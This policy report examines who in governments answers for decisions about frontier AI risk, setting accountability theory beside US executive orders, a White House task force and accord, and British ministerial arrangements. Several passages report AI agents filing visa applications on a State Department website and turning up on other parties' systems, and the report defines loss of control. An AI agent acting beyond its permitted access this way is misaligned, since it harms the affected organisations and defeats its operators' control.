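# Who is accountable within governments for decisions about AI risk

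## What does it mean for an official to be accountable for a risk?

Accountability for AI risk within a government concerns who has to explain what the state did, or failed to do, about AI systems that could cause very large harm. Ministers, civil servants, heads of agencies and military commanders may have to explain themselves to parliaments, courts, auditors and their own superiors. Most of the ideas involved come from political theory and the study of public administration, where scholars developed them by studying accounting frauds, oil spills and terrorist attacks.

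### The risks and the decisions

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large that a society could not readily recover from it or compensate for it. Concern about such risks from AI is mainly about frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A model drops out of this category as stronger ones appear, so an official who understood last year's frontier models may know little about this year's.

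Catastrophic harm could come from misuse, where a person uses a model for harm such as designing a pathogen, or from loss of control, where an AI system follows a course that its operators did not intend and cannot stop. Attacks on infrastructure such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals could start either way, since a criminal might direct the attack or a system might carry it out without instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks similarly, placing cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. It adds a third group, systemic risks, which includes effects on the labour market.

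Officials have better evidence for some AI risks than for others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence of AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud as strong, with many incidents and rapid growth. On biological misuse, it relies on a warning from an international group of experts, who believe that improving models are lowering the expertise an attacker needs. An official who waits for incidents before acting will probably be late in addressing risks like this one, for which there is little evidence beyond the judgment of specialists.

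Governments take five kinds of decision about all this:

1. Assessing the risk: which models to test, for which dangers, and how far to trust the results.
2. Passing on warnings: whether a finding goes to a minister, another department, an ally or the public, and how fast.
3. Restricting or permitting development: whether to delay, forbid, license or leave alone the training and release of a model.
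4. Using AI in the state's own work, from a benefits office to a weapon.
5. Responding to incidents: who takes charge when a system does harm, what to shut down and whom to tell.

Each of the five includes the option of doing nothing, and officials often take that option without anyone writing down that they took it.

### The parts of accountability

Politicians like the word "accountability" but seldom define it. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it much more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

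Under this definition, the actor may be one official or a whole agency, but the forum must be a particular person or body, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. A ministry that publishes its test results online is being transparent, which helps forums do their work, but publication alone doesn't make it accountable, because no one in particular has to read the results and no one can demand a reply. The obligation to answer may be formal, such as a summons to a committee, or informal, such as a press conference that a minister cannot decently avoid. In either case, the actor is not free to stay silent or choose a convenient story. The actor must give reasons for what it did, so a press release full of achievements is not enough. The forum must be able to question the answer, say that it is inadequate, and approve or condemn the conduct.

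Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last part, consequences, or whether reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely supplying information. Sanctions need only be possible, so a forum that examines a decision and finds nothing wrong has still held someone to account. He also prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because an ombudsman in many countries cannot punish anyone but still gets wrongs put right. An audit office is in a similar position. It exposes mismanagement, and parliament then presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency.

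Accountability in this sense differs from control because it concerns past conduct. A minister who orders an agency to test a model, or cuts its budget, directs what the agency does next without asking it to explain what it has done. Still, expecting to be questioned later affects what officials do now, and Bovens counts this effect among the purposes of accountability.

Looking backward is awkward for catastrophic risk, because a hearing held after a catastrophe would come too late to repair much. But under the definition, officials answer for their *conduct*, which a committee can examine while the harm is still only possible. It can judge how officials reached a decision (process accountability) without waiting to judge the outcome (outcome accountability).

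Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with this one.

Responsibility is a task or duty someone holds, whether or not anyone can make them answer for it. For example, a civil servant is responsible but not accountable if a government's emergency plan names her as the owner of the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks and no superior or committee ever asks what she has done about it.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. A court might order a ministry to compensate patients after its AI system leaked their records. The treasury would pay, and the official who bought the system may never have to explain the purchase.

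Blame is a judgment that someone did wrong, and anyone can make that judgment, with or without a hearing. Newspapers may blame a minister for a disaster that struck in her first week in office, though a hearing might clear her.

### The problem of many hands

Bovens's definition needs an actor, and in a large government it can be hard to find one. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Policies pass through committees and across desks, as Bovens describes it, and the people who contributed an idea have often left before it takes effect or before its faults show. (Thompson uses "responsibility" for having contributed to an outcome, which is a different thing from holding a task. "Contribution"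 is a safer word for what he means.)

The traditional answer in government is that the person at the top is responsible for everything. Thompson thinks this distorts the idea of responsibility. Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) returns to the familiar ritual in which a leader announces "I accept full responsibility". The announcement reassures the public that someone is in charge and makes the leader look brave. It typically does the leader little harm, and it often ends the search for others who had a part in the failure. When a leader is penalized, it may be for an outcome the leader could not have prevented.

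In *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, Bendor and Swistak (2025) offer a formal proof that accountability unites democracy with merit-based bureaucracy, which many scholars had thought were in conflict. Performance reviews are central to their idea of merit. A superior who reviews subordinates properly is a forum for each of them, so a chain of command need not hide the people inside it. But the proof concerns a system in which every individual and group is accountable, while Thompson's complaint is about governments where questioning goes no further than the minister.

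The other common answer is to hold the organisation responsible as a whole. Thompson objects that this makes all its members equally to blame or excuses them all, whatever each one did. Bovens gives the example of the frauds at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, where it matters a good deal whether someone was the director who ordered secret accounts, the head of finance who condoned them, or a statistician who was just processing data. Collective blame also affects individuals in practice, because people inside the organisation still bear the penalties and carry out the reforms. Thompson accepts fining or condemning organisations, but objects to holding only the organisation responsible.

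Thompson proposes judging each official by whether their act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted without the excuse of ignorance or compulsion. The judgment depends heavily on how strictly one interprets these tests, and *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) goes through the usual excuses.

"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in a bureaucracy, where one official can easily replace another. But if this excuses the first official, it also excuses every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of some other act that was enough to produce it.

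Ignorance does not excuse an official if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive is accountable for a subordinate's mistake, even without having foreseen that particular mistake, if mistakes of that kind were likely and a competent person would have guarded against them.

An official who says "I had no choice" usually had only unpleasant choices, and one can still ask which was the least bad.

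Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly. In an oil spill, for example, perhaps no one person caused the environmental damage, while a few identifiable people caused the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well.

Under this approach, responsibility comes in degrees. In *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's work, Dobel (1988) explains that officials who fought a policy are less responsible than those who pushed it, and those with more knowledge or resources are more responsible than those with less. Officials also remain responsible for what they contributed in earlier jobs. Thompson blamed Abe Beame, mayor of New York during its fiscal crisis, for the accounting practices that had led to the crisis, because Beame had earlier been the city's controller and budget director. He did not blame Beame for the measures he had to take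 as mayor.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think Thompson overstated the problem. They consider claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility "too quick" and attribute them more to the method of analysis than to the facts. Thompson himself concedes that after a great disaster, the faults of all the officials can add up to far less than the harm. That seems right, and it is a reason to settle who will answer for what before anything goes wrong.

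### A memo that never arrives

Suppose a government agency tests a frontier model three weeks before its release. The testers find that, with its safeguards off, the model can attack the control systems of a water utility. The head of the agency sends the technology ministry a memo urging a delay. A director at the ministry doubts the finding and asks for a second opinion, which takes a month. The minister's private office, which chooses what she reads, leaves the memo out of her papers because the matter looks unsettled. The company releases the model on schedule. Two months later, criminals use it to cut off a city's water for nine days.

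In the plain sense of holding the task, the agency was responsible for assessing the risk and warning of it, the director for handling the warning, and the minister for deciding. Judged by contribution to the outcome, the director is most at fault. It was sensible to ask for a second opinion, but not one that would arrive after the release. He may protest that the minister would have waited too, but that is a form of the excuse that someone else would have done the same. The private office followed its routine, and the fault there may lie with whoever set the routine up.

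The head of the agency did give a warning, but he knew the release date and heard nothing back, so perhaps he should have telephoned. Thompson, in *Restoring Responsibility* (2004), thinks we too seldom ask what people ought to do when others fail to do what they should.

The minister's accountability is harder to judge. If she had told her staff to keep technical warnings away from her, her ignorance was deliberate. If she had spent two years in office without a rule for urgent warnings, it was probably negligent, because she could have foreseen that some memo would go astray, though not this particular one. If she had made a good rule and her staff broke it, she has a real excuse.

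Who can make these people answer is a separate matter. In a parliamentary system it might go like this:

| Official | Forum | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Parliament | Hostile questions, loss of her post |
| Director | The ministry's most senior civil servant | A poor appraisal, a transfer, disciplinary action |
| Private office staff | Their superiors | A reprimand |
| Head of the testing agency | The minister, auditors, a parliamentary committee | A critical report, no second term |

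The director contributed most but answers to a colleague in private. The official who has to answer in public, and could lose her job, never saw the memo. Parliament may well accept her resignation without ever learning the director's name.

The case raises several questions to ask about any arrangement for dealing with AI risk. The first is who decides. Formally the minister did, but in practice a director decided by letting the date pass. The second is what power the decision-maker has. If the law gave the ministry no means of delaying a release, the director's inaction that month did not cause the release, but he could still have warned the water utility and should be judged on his failure to do so. The third is to whom the decision-maker answers. The director answered to one superior, who might have preferred to keep the matter quiet.

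The fourth question is what consequences an official faces for failure, and it is best asked as if the attack had never happened. The director would still have gone a month without acting on the memo, and most likely nobody would have asked him about it.

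## Who in the United States government is responsible for AI risk?

No federal law in the United States names an official who must act when a frontier model proves dangerous. As of December 2026, officials rely on executive orders, the charter of a temporary task force and voluntary agreements with companies. The president could rewrite the orders and the charter, or abandon the agreements, without Congress's approval. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to the executive branch, but it cannot give officials powers over private companies beyond those the Constitution and Congress have granted.

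### Executive Order 14409

Donald Trump signed the most detailed of these documents, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then assigns tasks, mostly in defending computer systems.

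| Task | Who holds it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Defend national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 30 days |
| Defend military systems | Secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) | 30 days |
| Issue directives on civilian federal systems; help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | Secretary of homeland security, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 30 days |
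| Form a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws | Treasury secretary, with others | 30 days |
| Look for grant money for detecting flaws | Director of the Office of Management and Budget | 30 days |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | 60 days |
| Set up model testing and a voluntary framework | Secretaries of the Treasury, war and homeland security | 60 days |
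| Prioritise prosecuting AI-assisted computer crime | Attorney general | None set |

A forum would find some of these duties much easier to examine than others. It could check whether CISA issued its directives within 30 days. But the secretary of war had to "prioritize" cyber defence by taking "appropriate and expeditious action", and it is hard to say what would count as failing to do that.

It is unclear who is responsible for forming the clearinghouse. The sentence that creates it names the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the secretary of war and the secretary of homeland security. Because of its commas, it could mean that the Treasury secretary forms the clearinghouse after consulting the others, or that the three secretaries form it together. If the clearinghouse missed a serious flaw, each official could use this ambiguity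 to deflect blame.

Section 3, on frontier models, requires the three secretaries to set up a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and fix a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's code-breaking and signals intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. In effect, the director decides which models are covered, and the order assigns no other decision about models as clearly. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't easily learn whether the director set the threshold sensibly. The tests also measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

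The secretaries must also design a voluntary framework for companies. A company that joins can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. They may get the model well before the public does. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

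Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, but it does not ban licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies hold under other statutes. An official who wanted to hold back a model would therefore need authority from outside section 3.

Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that a party could enforce in court against the government or its officers. If the NSA director never set a threshold, and a model that any sensible threshold would have caught then attacked a hospital, the hospital could not sue the director for disobeying the order. Such clauses are routine in executive orders, but this one leaves enforcement to the president who signed the order.

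### The unpublished framework

The companies received the voluntary framework at a White House meeting on 4 August, just after the 60 days ran out. The administration does not plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), so the public knows about it only through people who talked to reporters.

By their accounts, the framework applies to closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry US officials most. During the review, companies would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and limit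 their own employees' access to it. The limit on employee access is surprisingly strict for a voluntary scheme, since it restricts what a company does with its own model before release.

A group of officials runs the review, rather than a single agency. The NSA director decides where the threshold lies, but nobody has publicly named the official who decides what to conclude from a review or whether to ask a company to wait. The review's design therefore creates the "problem of many hands", in which so many people share in a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

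### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on social media on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Only Ferguson heads a body that can sue an AI company. All four report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

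The Force's legal basis is thin. It rests on Trump's post and on a charter, which its members adopted at their first official meeting on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. ExecutiveGov attributes the Force to an executive order of 29 September, but the order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not mention a task force. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents and gives the science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition.

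The public learned the charter's contents from a copy that the news outlet POLITICO obtained. The Croatian broadcaster N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* relays them. The Force is to identify measures that would better prepare the government and industry for threats to the country, with particular attention to biosecurity and the water supply. It must also report on cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. It has 120 days, ending around 12 February 2027 if counted from the charter's adoption. Wiles can extend the Force or move its functions to another agency.

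The leaders have divided the work, and their division is clearer than anything in section 3 of the June order. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* sets it out:

- Michael leads on incident reporting and response.
- Kupor leads on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads on law enforcement and responsibility.
- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the accord with AI companies.

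Kupor's assignment is hard to explain, because his office manages the federal workforce and has no apparent expertise in power grids or water systems. Clayton has defended the leaders' "diverse skill sets", but a committee examining a failure in critical infrastructure might reasonably ask why CISA, which normally handles this work, was not in charge.

The Force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess the risks. Its report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Clayton told CNBC that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until March, would lead the study. The charter reportedly lists Sacks as an outside adviser, a role with less to lose than an official's if the study turns out badly. The study is the main new task that anyone has received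 on biological risk and loss of control, which the June order's tests largely miss.

The Force's most practical project is a system through which companies would report "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" to the government. Its leaders have spoken as though reporting were already compulsory. After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed visa applications on a State Department website, they warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Their statement called notification a duty, not an option, but set no penalty, according to the Polish outlet RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To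 Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

The charter has the Force examine whether the law should require companies to report incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. This suggests that federal law does not already require it. For now, a company that did not report an incident would defy the Force without clearly breaking any federal reporting rule.

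### The accord with AI companies

On 29 September, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* explains that signing was voluntary and that the agreement appears to have no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding".

The Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* lists four commitments the companies made: to set up internal controls that track what their models can do, form teams to run the controls, work with independent outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. The Hungarian outlet 444's *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026) points out that the companies in essence choose their own auditors and overseers.

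The deadlines for these commitments came later. Members of the Force met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the timetable from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

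The accord is mainly about companies' duties, but the dates also matter for officials. Clayton and Cairncross lead the group that is supposed to see the accord implemented, so in January anyone can ask them which companies hired an auditor, whom they hired and what the government did about any that hadn't. They could answer that they had no power to compel anyone, but it would be hard for them to claim that implementation was someone else's job.

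### Prosecutors

Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Attorney General Todd Blanche created the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. It coordinates criminal and civil cases, prevents overlapping investigations, recommends priorities, and develops guidance on prosecutions and on companies' compliance. It also works with Clayton's Force and takes over an AI task force that the previous attorney general announced in January.

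Blanche's designees, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, co-chair the task force. If it asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. The memorandum does not appear to require separate approval, though the National Law Review expects notification to slow investigations. ExecutiveGov notes that prosecutors may skip notification in an emergency.

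Apart from any effect on speed, this notification rule could make it harder to tell who is accountable. If a case against an AI company is dropped without announcement, the decision may have been made by the local prosecutor, the co-chairs or someone who talked to both. A task force that can influence a case without formally approving it may leave no record of who made the decision.

Prosecutors also act only after the fact. Section 4 of the June order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. Federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it applies more easily to a criminal who directs a model than to a company whose agents break in without being told to. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes Clayton as saying, "If your product does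 that, you are responsible," but a court would need more than that to hold the company liable.

### The Commerce Department and the budget office

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. The center tests models by agreement with developers and does not regulate anyone. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, *a blueprint for a federal framework*, counts developers' partnerships with the center among the existing building blocks of a federal safety framework.

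The June order does not mention the center. The three secretaries need only consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. So the civilian body set up to test frontier models makes no decisions under the order, while the NSA makes the main one. The center also has no statute behind it. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* was still asking Congress for its "formal authorization". A commerce secretary can therefore rename, shrink or close the center, and it would be hard to argue that doing so broke the law.

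The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, sets rules for how civilian agencies use AI in their own work. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires every agency to appoint a chief AI officer and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight, and they must stop using any system that does not comply. The chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing but must report the waiver to the budget office. The rules exclude national security systems.

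If a faulty system wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, that person has a fairly clear way to find out who was responsible, because there is a named officer, a required assessment and, if someone waived the safeguards, a written decision. Nothing comparable exists when an official decides not to object to the release of a frontier model, though that decision could do far more harm.

### Who could stop a release?

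| Official or body | Assess a model | Ask a company to act | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA director | Before release, if the company provides it | Yes | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement with the company | Yes | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Through its members' agencies | Yes | No |
| FTC and Justice Department | In the course of an investigation | Yes | Only by persuading a court that the company is breaking the law |
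| Agency chief AI officers | For their agency's own use | As customers | No, but they can help stop their agency's use |

A president might try to block a release with emergency economic powers or export controls. Neither of the two executive orders relies on those powers to block releases, and a company would probably challenge the attempt in court.

If the testers in the earlier water utility example work for the NSA, they have the model only because the company handed it over. The director can find that the model meets the threshold, but that doesn't oblige the company to delay its release. A group of officials from several agencies then has to decide whether to ask for more time. The company can refuse, and if the officials can't agree, the model comes out on schedule. Officials could still warn the utility, most obviously through CISA, but the company's confidentiality terms might hinder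 this.

Afterwards, the NSA director would answer to the secretary of war, the president and, mostly behind closed doors, committees of Congress. Wiles, who can decide whether the Force continues, needed no Senate confirmation and in practice answers only to the president. The president has the strongest sanctions, because he can dismiss any of these officials. But his policy is not to impede releases, so he would be judging officials for having done roughly what he wanted.

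Officials can influence AI companies even without formal power. A company that sells to the government, and knows that the FTC and the Justice Department may investigate it, has good reason to do as officials ask. When Anthropic's agents turned up on other people's systems, Clayton recalled telling the company, "you need to get in there and assist the entities". *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the June order "AI Governance by Phone Call". Informal requests can work much faster than regulation, but they leave much less of a written record for a committee to review.

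### Coordination without regulation

The administration's first argument is that the United States is in a race with China. In an interview reported in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would expose the country to adversaries. On this view, a rule that delays American models makes Americans less safe. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance has also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

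There is also a practical argument for coordination. The NSA knows about hacking, the health department about pathogens and the Treasury about banks, and no single regulator would soon match their combined expertise. Companies may also be more candid with officials who are not building a case against them. Clayton wants a dialogue in which the government stays informed without "holding people back". He expects oversight to develop as it did in finance, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) worked out risk models with the industry.

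The Federal Reserve and the SEC talk to banks and brokers who know that these agencies can also inspect and penalize them. Clayton, a former SEC chair, has no such powers over AI companies in his present post, so the comparison with finance helps him less than it seems to.

Both supporters and skeptics of regulation have criticized the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about too much regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Some smaller companies fear that "government-approved" models will drive out their own, and they would have trouble proving this or finding anyone to complain to.

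Democrats in Congress have raised accountability most directly. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership, told Nolan's newsletter that this oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". She has also complained that the Force lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer has questioned whether the Force will produce real protections or only publicity.

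Clayton chairs the Force, Michael is responsible for incident reporting, and the NSA director is responsible for the threshold. A determined committee could summon and question all three, so the claim that nobody is answerable is too strong. But the critics are right about the most important decision, whether to try to delay a dangerous model, because no one has publicly been given responsibility for it.

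The administration's case against regulation doesn't explain the gap either. An administration that believes licensing would lose the race with China could still name one official to decide when the government will ask a company to wait, and have that official write down the reasons. Neither step would delay a safe model. The Force's term may end in February, and its four leaders would then return to their ordinary jobs. Unless Wiles extends the term or gives the work to someone else, any committee that later asks who was in charge of incident reporting will find that the responsible body no longer exists.

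## Who is responsible in Britain, the European Union and China?

British ministers have taken responsibility for managing AI risk but have no legal power to stop a model's release. The European Commission has that power, with considerable discretion over whether to use it. Chinese authorities can stop almost anything, and their officials answer mainly to superiors, who may send them to prison after a disaster.

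### Britain's minister in two departments

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and promptly broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was created in 2023. The business department took over science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The government moved other parts of DSIT elsewhere, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.

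| Work | Department | Does the AI minister share in it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy, business adoption, data infrastructure, semiconductors | BIST | Yes |
| AI strategy, AI in public services, the AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cabinet Office | Yes |
| Cyber policy, the Government Digital Service | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) | No |

The Minister for Artificial Intelligence, Kanishka Narayan, holds a joint post in BIST and the Cabinet Office. He is a minister of state, a middle rank, though he attends Cabinet. The senior ministers above him are Louise Haigh at the Cabinet Office and Jonathan Reynolds at BIST, according to *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). Narayan's brief, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, puts "AI policy" in BIST and "AI Strategy" in the Cabinet Office, but the two are hard to separate. Licensing frontier models, for example, would be a matter of policy, but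 an AI strategy would be expected to address it too.

Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. She points out that the minister no longer has a united department behind him, and she wants Burnham to demand clearer responsibilities. But the joint post has one advantage for accountability, because Narayan is the AI minister in both departments and can't blame a counterpart if AI policy and AI strategy conflict.

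He has no such control over cyber policy. Burnham's changes separated it from AI security for the first time, according to The Record, although hacking is among the AI dangers for which governments have the best evidence. On 12 October Narayan announced that he, the security minister and the DCMS cyber minister would together lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that DCMS, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would also work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents. Because three ministers share the lead, each could blame the others if the search misses a serious flaw.

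The new AI Taskforce has a similar problem. Narayan leads it, and Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, Britain's most senior civil servant, while Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. The government's press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, cited the Vaccines Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic as a model of "clear accountability to the Prime Minister". Accountability in the AI Taskforce is less clear, because its leader and chair do not report to the same person. Its stated remit is public services and growth, so it would not clearly be responsible for handling a warning about a dangerous model.

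### The prime minister's committee

On 30 November, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He was giving evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons' specialist committees. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he also told the chairs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in Cabinet and was now extremely relieved he had.

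A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. Because the prime minister chairs this one, it can settle disputes between departments quickly, and Parliament knows whom to ask about the result. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, states that the committee's purpose is to unlock the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely", but does not list its members or give its terms of reference. It is therefore still unclear which decisions must go to the committee and which Narayan can take alone.

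Deciding things this way also makes it harder to hold individual ministers accountable. Ministers who argued against a decision must defend it in public or resign, and committee papers normally stay closed for about 20 years. If the committee discussed a warning and did nothing, MPs could blame the prime minister, but they would struggle to find out who had wanted to act and who had talked the others out of it.

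Burnham did make it harder to plead ignorance later. He had AISI publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks, and he read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee.

### AISI's lack of statutory powers

AISI is well funded and, at least on paper, has access to the top of government. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In August 2025, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to him and to the science secretary, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Burnham's move of AISI to the Cabinet Office puts the whole institute closer to Downing Street.

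AISI has no right to see a model. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (AISI's original name), presented its research as a first step that would "inform our regulatory framework". Three years later, developers still deal with it voluntarily. British regulators have no power to test an AI system before release or to block one that poses unacceptable risks, as Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

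That same month, AISI published a letter reporting that, by Anthropic's own account, only organisations in the United States could use the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not give a full list. He conceded that a country relying on other people's technology can't assume such access will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. British officials can lose access to a model if the American government or the developer decides to withhold it, and they have no legal means of getting it back.

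In the earlier example of a model that can attack a water utility, AISI might test the model and Narayan might hear about it the same day. He could call the company, warn the utility and raise the matter with the prime minister's committee. If the company still wanted to release the model, neither he nor Burnham could forbid the release.

However, "we had no power" is a weaker excuse for a British government than for an American one. A British government usually controls a majority in the House of Commons and can get most of the laws it asks for, so going without a power for years is largely its own choice. Ministers have known about this gap for some time. In mid-2025, the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether the government would make testing before deployment compulsory, and replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that it would bring forward AI legislation. In October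 2026, Narayan was still saying that the government would legislate "wherever necessary", and he told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the AI minister's plans, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and ministers want to amend it to cover some AI incidents. Polo thinks even the incident-reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an attack. The Commons business committee has since called for a separate regulator that could pause training or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for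 an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

### Ministers answer for policy, accounting officers for money

Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, ministers explain and defend to Parliament everything their departments do, including the work of civil servants. DSIT's *Accounting Officer System Statement 2025* (2025) describes this as a duty "to account, and be held accountable" for policies, decisions and actions. Courts do not enforce this duty. MPs can question a minister and criticise the answers, but the minister normally stays in office as long as the prime minister and the governing party want.

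A minister can also meet the obligation to reply without revealing much. In September, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about the report that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes part of the reply, in which Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also be a source of solutions. The same month, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied in eight sentences, enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*, and said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

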